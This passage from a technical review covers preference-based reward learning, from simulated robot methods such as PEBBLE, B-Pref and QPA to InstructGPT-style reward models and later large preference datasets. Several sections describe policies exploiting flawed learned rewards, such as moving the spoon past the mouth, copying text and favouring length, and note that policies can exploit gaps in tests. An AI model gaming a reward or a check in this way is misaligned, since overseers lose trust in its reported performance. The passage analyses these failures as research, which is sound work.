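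Finally, they trained policies on the learned rewards, using only a fixed set of recorded trajectories. Policies from all five methods performed about equally well, and on par with or slightly below policies trained on the true reward. Better predictions of people's choices did not lead to better behaviour here. Training only on recordings gave the policies little chance to find new behaviour that the reward model overrates, which is where a posterior might help most. Zhou and Biyik leave using the posterior to prevent such exploitation to future work.

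## Simulated robot tasks with limited comparisons: PEBBLE and B-Pref

Much of the later work on simulated robots kept the neural reward model and the 2017 training loop, but tried other ways to reduce the comparisons and practice time needed. The 2017 robot policies were trained with TRPO, an on-policy algorithm, which learns only from the current policy's rollouts and then discards them. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) switched to an off-policy algorithm, which stores old experience and learns from it many times. It also had the robot explore before anyone compared clips. Most of the evidence below comes from scripted teachers, programs that compare two clips using the task's true reward.

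### Exploring before the first question

An untrained policy moves more or less at random, so its clips look alike and are hard to judge. Ibarz and colleagues had avoided this problem by starting from demonstrations, which are expensive to collect. PEBBLE instead starts with 10,000 steps of exploration, during which the policy earns the reward

log ‖s − sₖ‖,

where s is the robot's current state and sₖ is the k-th closest state in its stored experience. A robot that lies still keeps producing states close to earlier ones and earns little, while an unfamiliar posture earns more. The first questions can then show varied behaviour.

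This helps most when a robot can reach many different states quickly. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Hejna and Sadigh (2022) found little benefit on manipulation tasks, probably because a robot arm must reach and handle a particular object before anything relevant happens.

### Relabelling old experience

PEBBLE trains its policy with soft actor-critic (SAC). Each stored step consists of a state s, an action a, a reward and the next state s′. From these steps, a network called the critic learns Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after taking action a in state s. The policy then moves towards actions with a high Q. Leaving out a bonus for varied actions, the critic's target for each stored step is

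r̂(s, a) + γ Q(s′, a′),

where r̂ is the learned reward, a′ is an action the current policy would take in s′, and γ = 0.99 makes later rewards count slightly less.

Rewards stored before the latest round of comparisons come from outdated versions of the reward model, and small errors in them add up. If each outdated reward for some behaviour is too high by 0.1, then with a discount factor of 0.99, the estimated value of continuing that behaviour forever is too high by 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10.

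Lee and colleagues solve this by recomputing the reward of every stored step whenever the reward model changes, so that all the steps describe the same task. The stored states and actions remain valid because they record how the robot moved, which does not depend on anyone's preferences. Only the rewards go out of date, and the reward model can replace them without any new practice. Ibarz and colleagues had done much the same with DQN in the Atari games.

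The critic still needs more training to correct its old estimates, and the new rewards are only as accurate as the latest reward model. Even so, relabelling significantly improved performance in Lee and colleagues' test on a four-legged walking robot with 1,400 comparisons, and adding exploration improved it further.

### Comparison budgets and results

The table shows how many comparisons PEBBLE used in simulation. The last column estimates how long a person would take to complete the largest budget at 3 to 5 seconds per comparison, the contractors' pace in 2017.

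| Tasks | Comparison budgets tested | Time to answer the largest budget |
|---|---|---|
| Running cheetah, two-legged walker, four-legged walker | 400, 700 and 1,400 | 1.2–1.9 hours |
| Closing a drawer, opening a window, opening a door, pressing a button | 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 | 8–14 hours |
| Opening a drawer, sweeping an object into place | 25,000 and 50,000 | 42–69 hours |

With 1,400 comparisons, PEBBLE matched SAC trained with the true reward on all three locomotion tasks. It also matched SAC on the six manipulation tasks. Lee and colleagues compared it with a version of the 2017 method that used PPO, a newer on-policy algorithm. Even with 2,100 comparisons, that version did worse on the locomotion tasks than PPO trained with the true reward. The two systems differ in their reinforcement learning algorithm, their exploration and their choice of questions, so the difference in their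 scores can't be attributed to any one change. Adding exploration to the older method improved it on two of the three locomotion tasks.

The researchers also answered questions themselves. They taught the one-legged hopper to do a backflip with 50 comparisons, down from 900 in 2017, and taught the four-legged robot to wave a front leg with 200. When trained on its hand-written reward, the two-legged walker earned the maximum score using only one leg. With 200 human comparisons, it learned to walk on both legs. Each trial took at most an hour of human time, but the trainers knew the system well, and the results are videos rather than scores.

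### Simulated teachers that make mistakes

A scripted teacher that always picks the clip with the higher reward is more reliable than any person. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark with six simulated teachers, five of which depart from this ideal in one way each:

| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with the higher true reward |
| Stochastic | Chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1 |
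| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Skip | Declines to answer when both clips have too little reward |
| Equal | Calls a tie when the two rewards are close |
| Myopic | Gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the step after it |

The myopic teacher puts about two thirds of the weight on the last 10 steps of a 50-step clip. The thresholds for skipping and for ties are 10% of the current policy's average reward over the length of a clip, so they rise as the policy improves. If a policy earns 500 over 1,000 steps, a 50-step clip earns 25 on average, and the teacher calls a tie when two clips differ by less than 2.5 in reward.

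Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and the PPO version of the 2017 method on two walking tasks and two manipulation tasks, with ten runs each. PEBBLE did better in most cases. Both methods worked fairly well with the oracle, skip and equal teachers but often did poorly with the mistake and stochastic teachers, so wrong answers were more harmful than missing ones. On the four-legged robot, skips and ties were more useful than the oracle's forced choices.

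Lee and colleagues tried to reduce the harm by training on softened labels, which count the chosen clip as 0.95 preferred instead of 1, but the gain was marginal. They present this as following the 2017 method, but Christiano and colleagues changed the model's predicted probability, which nearly removes the influence of an obvious mistake. With softened labels, the same mistake still has a weight of about 0.95 in the gradient. The small gain is therefore weak evidence against the 2017 adjustment.

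### How much uncertainty helped

B-Pref also compared several rules for choosing questions, using PEBBLE on the four-legged robot with budgets of 1,000 and 2,000 comparisons:

- Uniform sampling picks pairs of clips at random.
- Disagreement sampling uses the 2017 ensemble rule.
- Entropy sampling picks pairs that a single reward model predicts at close to 0.5.
- Coverage sampling picks pairs that are as different as possible from one another.
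- Two hybrid rules first select uncertain pairs and then spread them out.

Choosing comparisons by disagreement or entropy worked best. Coverage was no better than random choice and took longer to compute. Lee and colleagues graph the gain from using uncertainty but do not give its size in the text.

The gain was also inconsistent across tasks. In the PEBBLE experiments, the two uncertainty rules beat random choice on the four-legged robot but not on the cheetah or the two-legged walker. They made little difference to closing a drawer or opening a window, and generally helped on the other four manipulation tasks. Hejna and Sadigh found that choosing questions by disagreement helped on some manipulation tasks, especially opening a drawer, and made no difference on others. These results suggest that choosing questions by uncertainty is more useful on harder tasks, although none of the studies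 varied difficulty alone.

Entropy sampling resembles volume removal but uses a point estimate instead of the posterior. Like volume removal, it gives identical clips the highest possible score. With the teacher that can call ties, the uncertainty rules produced more ties than the other rules but led to better policies. Ties still carry some information here because the reward model trains on them.

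A scripted oracle can also distinguish clips that differ only slightly in reward. When Hejna and Sadigh asked people instead, the pairs with the most disagreement often looked identical, so they had to include more random questions and let people skip some. Tests with an oracle may therefore overstate how well these rules would work with people.

### Questions about behaviour the policy has abandoned

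*Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) offers another reason why informative questions often fail to help. PEBBLE chooses its questions from stored experience, some of which comes from earlier versions of the policy. The reward models' predictions may differ most for strange behaviour that the current policy no longer produces. Answers about that behaviour improve the reward model but have little effect on what the policy learns next.

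Hu and colleagues first showed this in a small navigation task, where a point had to move from one corner of a square to the opposite corner. Training used only eight comparisons, each between two five-step clips. Both random and disagreement sampling often chose clips from places the current policy rarely visited. Choosing among recent clips led to faster learning.

They then measured how probable the clips' actions were under the current policy on three locomotion tasks. The actions in the clips PEBBLE chose had low probabilities. Restricting the questions to recent rollouts, with no other change to PEBBLE, raised these probabilities and considerably improved performance.

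Their full method, QPA, picks clips at random from the latest rollouts, usually the last 10, and needs only one reward model. It also takes half of each batch of experience used to train the critic from recent rollouts, and cuts each compared pair into 20 pairs of shorter clips that keep the original answer. The table gives means and standard deviations over five runs, with an oracle as the teacher. The first four rows show total rewards, and the last two show success rates.

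| Task | Comparisons | SAC with true reward | PEBBLE | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 100 | 949 ± 22 | 389 ± 163 | 803 ± 133 |
| Cheetah running | 100 | 812 ± 60 | 521 ± 162 | 653 ± 109 |
| Four-legged walking | 1,000 | 925 ± 20 | 491 ± 301 | 670 ± 302 |
| Humanoid standing | 10,000 | 503 ± 86 | 385 ± 124 | 467 ± 32 |
| Opening a drawer | 3,000 | 92% ± 17 | 58% ± 41 | 65% ± 43 |
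| Opening a door | 3,000 | 100% ± 0 | 80% ± 40 | 84% ± 15 |

QPA had a higher average than PEBBLE in all 15 combinations of task and budget that Hu and colleagues report, but on the manipulation tasks the differences are small relative to the variation between runs. These scores also combine the effects of all three changes. When Hu and colleagues added the changes one at a time, recent questions helped on their own, but the best results also required training the critic on more recent experience.

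Taking 20% or 50% of the questions from the whole store made QPA worse. Unlike the linear driving reward, a neural network trained on a few hundred answers may be accurate only near the behaviour those answers covered. This may also explain why QPA stopped improving on some tasks when the comparisons ended. The policy had perhaps reached the edge of the region where its reward was reliable.

Misalignment cannot explain every weak result for active query selection, because the 2017 ensemble chose only among clips from the latest rollouts and still sometimes did worse than choosing questions at random. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that on-policy methods do not have this problem. It arises in PEBBLE because PEBBLE keeps old experience, which helps train the policy but can be a poor source of questions.

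### Pre-training as a substitute for a prior

Hejna and Sadigh reduced the number of new comparisons by training the reward model on other tasks first. Comparisons about opening windows and drawers, for example, can teach it something about opening doors. They used model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which searches for starting weights ψ that minimise

Σ L(ψ − α∇L(ψ, Dᵢ), Dᵢ),

where L is the comparison loss, Dᵢ contains the comparisons for earlier task i, and α is a step size. The inner expression takes a gradient step on one task, and the outer loss measures how well the resulting weights fit that task. MAML therefore looks for weights that can adapt to any of the earlier tasks in very few steps.

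These starting weights act partly like a prior. They favour rewards similar to those of earlier tasks, and training for only a few steps preserves that similarity. After each round of answers, Hejna and Sadigh reset the reward model to the starting weights and refit it to all the answers so far, much as a Bayesian would combine the original prior with a larger data set. Continuing from the latest weights worked less well. Unlike a prior distribution, though, the starting weights don't indicate how confident the model should be in them.

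On six new manipulation tasks, the method used one twentieth of the comparisons in PEBBLE's largest budgets and reached a success rate near 100% on almost all of them. PEBBLE learned no useful policy with so few comparisons. However, the method's pre-training data contained 1.5 million comparisons (10 tasks, 25 variations of each, and 6,000 comparisons per variation), which a program labelled using the true rewards. The method therefore saves human answers only if rewards, or some other source of comparisons, are available for related tasks.

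Hejna and Sadigh also tested the method with human answers. One expert trained policies on four simulated tasks, which took between about 22 minutes and an hour each, including training between questions. The method learned to close a window, while PEBBLE could not. On the door-closing task, pre-training seems to have constrained the reward too much. The robot could close the door by slamming its arm into it, but the pre-trained reward encouraged it to grasp the handle first.

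Four people then trained a simulated arm to reach a point, giving 48 answers for each method. All four got better results with pre-training than with PEBBLE. Performance declined when a person's answers agreed with the true reward less than about 75% of the time.

### Tests on a physical arm

The real-robot test used a Franka Panda arm, but the policies had learned in simulation from artificial comparisons. Hejna and Sadigh then transferred them to the physical arm and measured how far from the goal the arm or block ended up:

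| Task | Average distance with pre-training (cm) | Average distance with PEBBLE (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching, goal 1 | 6.1 ± 4.1 | 10.5 ± 5.6 |
| Reaching, goal 2 | 5.6 ± 0.9 | 12.9 ± 6.7 |
| Pushing a block, goal 1 | 18.8 ± 17.5 | 28.0 ± 6.5 |
| Pushing a block, goal 2 | 5.6 ± 3.5 | 17.3 ± 9.7 |

Pre-training gave a smaller average error for every goal, but all the averages were outside the limits Hejna and Sadigh set for success, which were 2.5 cm for reaching and 5 cm for pushing. The test shows that the advantage carries over to a physical robot, which the simulation does not match exactly. It does not test the full loop, because nobody compared clips of the physical arm and the arm did not practise on the learned reward.

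Simulated answers remain common, and Zhou and Biyik still used them for their main tests in 2026.

### Accurate predictions from the wrong reward

More comparisons do not always lead to a better policy. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons for each of three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. The comparisons were artificial and error-free, and the reward models had all the information needed to determine the true reward.

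| Task | Accuracy on unseen comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

On all three tasks, the learned reward scored the bad policy above the one trained on the true reward, so the failures came from the reward model rather than the policy's training. Tien and colleagues call this reward misidentification, where the model predicts comparisons well but a policy trained on it behaves badly.

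In the feeding task, nearly all the rollouts approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to reward a smaller signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, instead of a smaller distance as it should have. Both shrink as the spoon approaches the mouth from the front, but the signed difference is negative behind the head, so the policy got more reward for moving the spoon past the mouth than for feeding the person. In the reaching task, high speed was slightly correlated with high reward, and the policy learned to fold the arm and spin it very fast.

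The data covered less behaviour than the number of comparisons might suggest, since 52,326 is exactly the number of pairs that 324 rollouts can form (324 × 323 / 2). The test comparisons came from separate rollouts, but the researchers generated those in the same way, by adding random actions to a skilled policy. High test accuracy therefore could not show how the reward model would score a fast-spinning arm.

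Irrelevant inputs, noisy answers and missing information also made the problem worse. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the reaching policy. Reward models trained on noisy answers could match the test accuracy of those trained on perfect answers and still produce far worse policies. When the reward model for feeding received no information about the food, success fell from 97% to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy that lacked the same information but trained on the true reward still succeeded 99% of the time.

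In the scratching task, performance rose sharply only when the researchers gave the reward model an extra input indicating whether the robot had just scratched successfully. Collecting more comparisons or using a larger network did not solve the problem. The hand-designed feature was still valuable, even though the neural network could in principle have computed it from its other inputs.

An ensemble may not detect this kind of error. If every reward model learns the same signed difference from the same rollouts, their predictions will agree behind the head, where they are all wrong. Tien and colleagues also tried penalising the policy for moving away from the behaviour in the comparisons, but the policy exploited the penalty too and performed even worse. They suggest that collecting new comparisons during training might help, as Ibarz and colleagues had found in Atari games.

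## Reward models for language models: InstructGPT and its predecessors

Tien and colleagues' robot reward models had to learn from comparisons which inputs mattered, and they sometimes learned the wrong ones. Text seems harder, because nobody can list the features that make a summary or an answer good. Researchers at OpenAI therefore started from a language model, a neural network that has learned to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) tested this approach on story continuations and summaries. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) concentrated on summaries of Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to requests that customers had sent to OpenAI's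 models, and introduced the result as InstructGPT.

### From predicting words to scoring answers

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, its layers produce a list of numbers that represents the text so far. A final layer turns this list into a score for every possible next token. In the version of GPT-2 that Ziegler and colleagues used, the list has 1,280 numbers and there are 50,257 possible tokens, so the final layer has about 64 million weights.

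To turn this into a reward model, researchers remove the final layer and add a single row of 1,280 weights, which start at random values. Let x be the prompt, y the answer, and h(x, y) the list of numbers at the answer's last token. The reward is then

r(x, y) = w · h(x, y).

This is a weighted sum of features, as in the driving work, but the features come from a network trained to predict text. Bayesian REX used the same form but froze the features and sampled only w. Here, gradient descent on the comparison loss changes both w and the layers that compute h, so the features adapt to the comparisons.

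This reward model gives a single score to a complete answer, although the policy chooses the answer one token at a time. The 2017 reward model scored every step.

People compare only answers to the same prompt, so the reward's zero point can differ from one prompt to the next. A poem that scores 2 is therefore not necessarily better than a recipe that scores 1. Before reinforcement learning, Stiennon et al. and Ouyang et al. shifted all the scores so that human-written answers averaged zero. This sets the overall average but does not remove the differences in zero point between prompts.

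### Three sets of comparisons

The table shows how each group trained its reward models. "Chance" is how often two people would agree if they answered at random.

| | Ziegler and colleagues | Stiennon and colleagues | Ouyang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in the reward model | 774 million | 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion | 6 billion |
| What people did | Picked the best of 4 texts | Picked the better of 2 summaries | Ranked 4 to 9 answers |
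| Amount of data | 5,000 choices for a style task, 60,000 for a summary task | 64,832 comparisons | Rankings for about 33,000 prompts |
| Passes over the data | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Agreement between labellers | 38% on sentiment, 46% on Reddit summaries (chance 25%) | 72% (chance 50%) | 73% (chance 50%) |

Ziegler and colleagues showed people four texts at a time because reading the prompt takes effort, and more options make better use of it. To handle four options, they extended the Bradley-Terry model:

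P(text b is best) = exp(r(x, b)) / (sum of exp(r(x, y)) over all four texts).

With two texts, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula. A choice among four can carry up to 2 bits of information, twice as much as a choice between two.

For the style tasks, the policy continued a passage from a book, and labellers picked the happiest or most vividly descriptive continuation. After the policy was trained on 5,000 choices, labellers preferred it to the original language model 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. Training on 20,000 choices gave no clear improvement. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that 5,000 were enough because language models can learn to recognise sentiment from very few labelled examples, as earlier work had shown.

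The trained policy's summaries were worse than their scores suggested. Labellers preferred them to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles, but the policy had mostly learned to copy. It copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit and 98% for news. Labellers slightly preferred summaries made by just copying the first three sentences of the text to the policy's own.

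Copying keeps a summary accurate, and Ziegler and colleagues instructed labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying. They also suspect that some labellers checked for copying because it was quick. The researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, but with the labellers only about 40%. A posterior over rewards would not have revealed this mismatch, because it would only have narrowed around a reward for copying.

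### Better labels and larger models in 2020

Stiennon and colleagues put much of their effort into label quality. They gave labellers detailed instructions and regular feedback, answered their questions in a shared chat room, and dismissed the least accurate labellers. On a subset of the comparisons, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%).

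Even so, the group usually collected only one answer per comparison, to get through as many comparisons as possible. Taking the majority of three answers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but tripled the labelling cost. Discarding answers that labellers were unsure about made the reward model less accurate.

People preferred the summaries from the group's 1.3-billion-weight policy to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a policy ten times as large, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. For the 6.7-billion-weight policy, it was about 65% even after the researchers adjusted for length. The adjustment matters because the policies had learned to write longer summaries. The reward model was also biased towards length. When people improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model scored the new version higher 63% of the time, while human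 judges preferred it 76% of the time.

Stiennon and colleagues also measured how accuracy grows with data and model size, using reward models with 160 million to 13 billion weights and 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data raised accuracy on unseen comparisons by about 1.1%, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8%. At these rates, the three doublings of data in the experiment would add about 3%, and the roughly six doublings of size would add about 11%. Within this range, increasing model size therefore improved accuracy more than adding data, and it required no additional human comparisons.

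The group trained each final reward model from 3 to 10 random starts and kept the version that best predicted held-out answers, because the order of the data and the initial values of w affected the result. An ensemble uses the differences between such runs to estimate epistemic uncertainty. The group had already done the training an ensemble needs, but used the runs only to select a single model.

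### Ranked lists in InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors rank between 4 and 9 answers to each prompt. A ranking of K answers gives K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 for 4 answers and 36 for 9. The 33,000 prompts therefore gave between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, before the researchers dropped ties.

At first, they shuffled all the pairs together, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass. In a list of 9, each answer belongs to 8 pairs, so shuffling makes the model train on the same answer at up to 8 separate times. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together:

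loss for one prompt = −(average of log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)) over all its pairs).

Averaging gives each prompt the same weight however many answers people ranked. It also saves computation, because the model processes each of the 9 answers once instead of processing them again for all 36 pairs.

Pairs from one ranking also contain less information than the same number of separate comparisons. Nine answers can be ranked in 362,880 ways, so a ranking carries at most 18.5 bits, while 36 independent comparisons, one for each pair, could carry 36 bits. A Bayesian who multiplied the probabilities of all 36 pairs as if they were independent would get too narrow a posterior.

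To test whether the reward model had learned the preferences of particular labellers, Ouyang and colleagues divided the labellers into five groups and trained on four at a time. The reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices of labellers they had trained on and 69.6% of the choices of the remaining group. Much of the remaining error was label noise. If two labellers agree 72.6% of the time, a model that always predicted the majority's choice would match only between 73% and 84% of individual answers, depending on whether labellers disagree a little on every pair of responses or a lot on some.

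In the main evaluation, labellers preferred the 175-billion-weight InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They also preferred a 1.3-billion-weight InstructGPT to the full-sized GPT-3. These figures reflect both the reward model and an earlier stage, in which the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate answers written by labellers. In a fairer test of the reward model, labellers preferred the 175-billion-weight InstructGPT 73% of the time to a model of the same size that had been through only the imitation stage.

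The extra training was cheap next to the original training of GPT-3. Reinforcement learning for the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3 itself. (One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day.)

### The KL penalty

All three groups also kept the policy close to the language model it started from. They trained it on

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)),

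where π(y | x) is the probability that the current policy writes answer y, ρ(y | x) is the probability that the starting model would have written it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another.

In Stiennon and colleagues' work, the final 6.7-billion-weight policy had a KL divergence of 14, so a typical summary it wrote was about a million times as probable as under the starting model. With β = 0.05, the average penalty was 0.7. Rewards are on the Bradley-Terry scale, so a penalty of this size would cancel the advantage of a summary that the reward model expects people to prefer 67% of the time.

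Ziegler and colleagues give the policy that maximises the penalised reward:

π(y | x) is proportional to ρ(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β).

This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the starting model in place of the prior. But it is a distribution over answers and contains no information about which other reward functions would fit the comparisons.

The formula also shows how sensitive the policy is to errors in the reward. Suppose two answers are equally probable at the start and the reward model mistakenly scores one of them 0.1 higher. With β = 0.05, the best policy writes that answer 7.4 times as often as the other. With β = 0.02, the value used for InstructGPT, the ratio is about 150.

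Stiennon's and Ziegler's groups write that the penalty encourages varied answers and keeps the policy's output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. For the style tasks, it also had to keep the text coherent, because labellers judged only the style. When Ziegler and colleagues removed the penalty in a test with an artificial sentiment reward, the policy repeated the same few words.

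They also discovered by accident how much the penalty contributes to fluency. A programming error reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty, and the policy trained overnight to produce what labellers rated lowest. The labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the policy learned to write it in response to every prompt. The text was still fluent because the policy remained close to ordinary language.

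Stiennon and colleagues tested the effect of weakening the penalty, using an earlier reward model. Summaries improved at first, then got worse even though the predicted reward kept rising. With the weakest penalties, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

The penalty is a rough substitute for epistemic uncertainty. It is based on the plausible assumption that the reward model becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the starting model. But the penalty is the same for a style that thousands of comparisons support and for an equally improbable style that nobody has judged, while a posterior over reward functions could in principle distinguish the two.

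### Stated and inferred reasons for a point estimate

In describing how they trained their reward models, none of the three groups gives a reason for choosing a point estimate over a posterior. They do explain several related choices:

- Ziegler and colleagues started from a language model because the reward model needs to understand language.
- They trained for one pass to avoid overfitting the small amount of human data. Ouyang and colleagues found that additional passes quickly made predictions worse.
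- Ouyang and colleagues used 6 billion weights instead of 175 billion because training the larger reward model was less stable and using it would have made reinforcement learning far more expensive. Early tests with the smaller one produced equally good policies.

Ziegler and colleagues also point out that active query selection would be compatible with their approach. They list several standard methods for choosing a batch of questions, which apply once people answer in batches, and leave this as an option for later work.

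The reasons for using a point estimate therefore have to be inferred. The most obvious is the number of weights, since a covariance matrix for billions of weights is far too large to store. But a posterior over only the last layer was still feasible, because that layer has 4,096 weights in the 6.7-billion-weight model, and their covariance matrix fits easily in memory. Brown and colleagues published a method for sampling the last layer in the same year as the summarisation work, so size alone cannot explain why the later InstructGPT work did not use such a posterior.

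Pre-training may have made a posterior seem less necessary. In the driving work, the prior and the careful choice of questions compensated for having very few answers. A language model already represents much of what matters in a text, so a few thousand comparisons can be enough to adapt it. But its learned features also make it easier to keep a posterior over the last layer.

Existing software probably mattered too. A reward model is a language model with a new output layer, and its comparison loss is an ordinary classification loss, so the same programs can train both kinds of model. The 2020 and 2022 systems also used the trained reward model to initialize the value function, a network that predicts the final reward while the answer is still incomplete. Unlike a single network, a set of posterior samples provides no obvious starting point for this. The groups could still have averaged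 several reward models to compute the reward itself, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017.

Buying comparisons in bulk also weakens the case for choosing each one carefully. The driving program questioned one person, whose patience was limited, and could base each question on the previous answer. Stiennon and colleagues sent large batches to teams of contractors, who worked thousands of hours. At this scale, a method that needed fewer questions could have saved a lot of money, but it would have had to work on whole batches and with answers from many people.

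Past results may also have discouraged the groups. By 2018, Ibarz and colleagues had dropped the ensemble from their Atari project because it chose questions no better than chance. Geoffrey Irving and Dario Amodei worked on both that project and the 2019 language paper, so the group knew of the result. However, the result was about choosing questions, and gave no reason to think that uncertainty would be useless for stopping a policy from exploiting the reward model.

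Convenience and the poor record of ensembles seem the most convincing of these explanations, because they apply even to the approximations that take little compute. The evidence for both explanations is still circumstantial.

### Millions of comparisons

By 2025, developers were training reward models on hundreds of times as many comparisons. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) from Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University trained models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights on 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. Both answers in a pair respond to the same question, and the one with more net votes counts as preferred. The researchers used the Bradley-Terry loss and a single pass over the data.

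The data generalised surprisingly well. In a preliminary test with 800,000 pairs from each source, reward models trained on StackExchange did better than those trained on Reddit or Quora. Training only on StackExchange's mathematics board worked almost as well as training on the whole site, even for tests unrelated to mathematics.

More data and larger models helped with some kinds of judgement but not others:

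- The loss fell steadily on tests with deliberately flawed answers, such as well-written answers that were irrelevant or contained factual errors.
- On questions with a correct answer, such as mathematics and coding problems, the larger models improved on more of the tests, while smaller ones improved little or not at all.
- On subjective preferences, there was no clear trend.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the subjective tests partly reward style, such as length, while their larger models were less sensitive to it. They also suggest that policies can exploit reward models because the reward models were trained on too little data. The improvement on flawed answers supports this, but these tests contain flaws that somebody thought of in advance, and a policy may find others during training.

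Forum votes work best for training a model before fine-tuning it on a smaller set of human comparisons. The group fine-tuned the models trained on forum votes on 7,000, 100,000 or 800,000 human judgements. Starting from forum votes improved results by more than 5% on many tests, and it helped more when there were fewer human judgements. Hejna and Sadigh had used comparisons from other tasks in a similar way for robots.

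Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, assembled an even larger set. They collected 40 million pairs, most of them from public data sets, and trained eight reward models on a selection of 26 million. Despite the name "human feedback", people checked only a small part of this data. The first stage covered about a million pairs and worked in eight rounds:

1. Train a reward model on pairs labelled by language models.
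2. Test it on pairs that people have carefully checked.
3. For each checked pair, find similar unlabelled pairs, and look for more of them where the reward model did badly.
4. Have several language models label the new pairs, showing them similar examples with human labels.

The number of similar pairs the program retrieves depends on p, the probability the reward model gave to the correct choice. It retrieves 8 when p is 0.5 or less, and 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, when p is higher. For example, it retrieves 4 pairs when p is 0.6 and 1 when p is 0.9. This form of active query selection needs no posterior because it looks for pairs similar to those the model is known to get wrong, but it can only find weaknesses that resemble something in the checked set.

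The second stage used no human labels. Two reward models, one from the first stage and one trained only on human-checked pairs, helped select data from the millions of remaining pairs, based on whether the models' predictions were consistent with the existing labels.

The table shows the accuracy of the four models built on the Qwen3 language model and of the best earlier open reward model in Liu and colleagues' comparison.

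| Reward model | Average over seven benchmarks | Benchmark of real human preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 0.6 billion weights | 70.9 | 65.3 |
| Skywork, 1.7 billion | 75.2 | 67.6 |
| Skywork, 4 billion | 77.8 | 69.5 |
| Skywork, 8 billion | 79.3 | 70.6 |
| Best earlier open model, 70 billion | 73.8 | 64.2 |

The model with 1.7 billion weights outperformed one about 40 times its size, which suggests that the data made most of the difference. The loss function seems to have mattered less. Among reward models based on one 27-billion-weight language model, those trained with modified losses all did worse on average than the one trained with the original loss, although Liu and colleagues caution that this may not hold for other models.

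Predictions of real human preferences also improved with size here, unlike in the WorldPM tests. One possible reason is that the Skywork data is mostly comparisons of answers to chatbot-style requests, so its labels are closer to the preferences in the test. The two groups also used different measures, with Wang and colleagues reporting loss and Liu and colleagues reporting accuracy.

Benchmark scores only partly predict how well a reward model will train a policy. Liu and colleagues found that raising the score on RewardBench, the most common benchmark, from about 80 to over 90 often brought no improvement on other tests. They also cite studies in which higher scores were associated with worse results in use.

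### Where developers still use learned rewards

Some tasks do not need a learned reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks whether a mathematical answer matches the known solution or whether code passes a set of tests. This requires no comparisons and leaves no reward model to exploit, although a policy may still exploit gaps in the tests. Liu and colleagues describe growing interest in such rewards, particularly for models that reason at length before they answer. They argue that learned reward models are still needed for complex human preferences, which simple rules often cannot capture.

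The Qwen team's training followed this pattern in 2025. Wang and colleagues put a reward model based on WorldPM into the team's internal RLHF pipeline and reported gains of 4% to 8% on in-house evaluations. They trained the policy with GRPO, which samples several answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Subtracting the average removes any constant that the reward model adds to the rewards of all answers to the same prompt.

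Language models have taken over part of the labellers' work. In the first stage of the Skywork project, a language model wrote a guideline for each pair of answers, listing what a good answer should contain. People then checked and corrected the guidelines for the pairs they labelled. Other developers have a language model judge the answers directly, sometimes after writing out its reasoning. In Liu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o averaged 70.4 as a judge, slightly below the smallest Skywork model. Skywork used its guidelines to help produce the comparisons, and the reward was still a single number from a network trained on the Bradley-Terry loss.

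## Repeating reward and policy training in language models

In the 2017 experiments, people kept comparing examples of a policy's latest behaviour as it trained, and policies did badly when all the comparisons were collected at the start. Repeating this process with a language model takes more effort, because each round needs new answers from the policy, more work from contractors, a new reward model and more reinforcement learning. A developer could avoid the repetition by training a reward model once and relying on it, but whether that works depends on how far the policy can change before the fixed reward model stops scoring its answers reliably.

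### A large reward model in place of people

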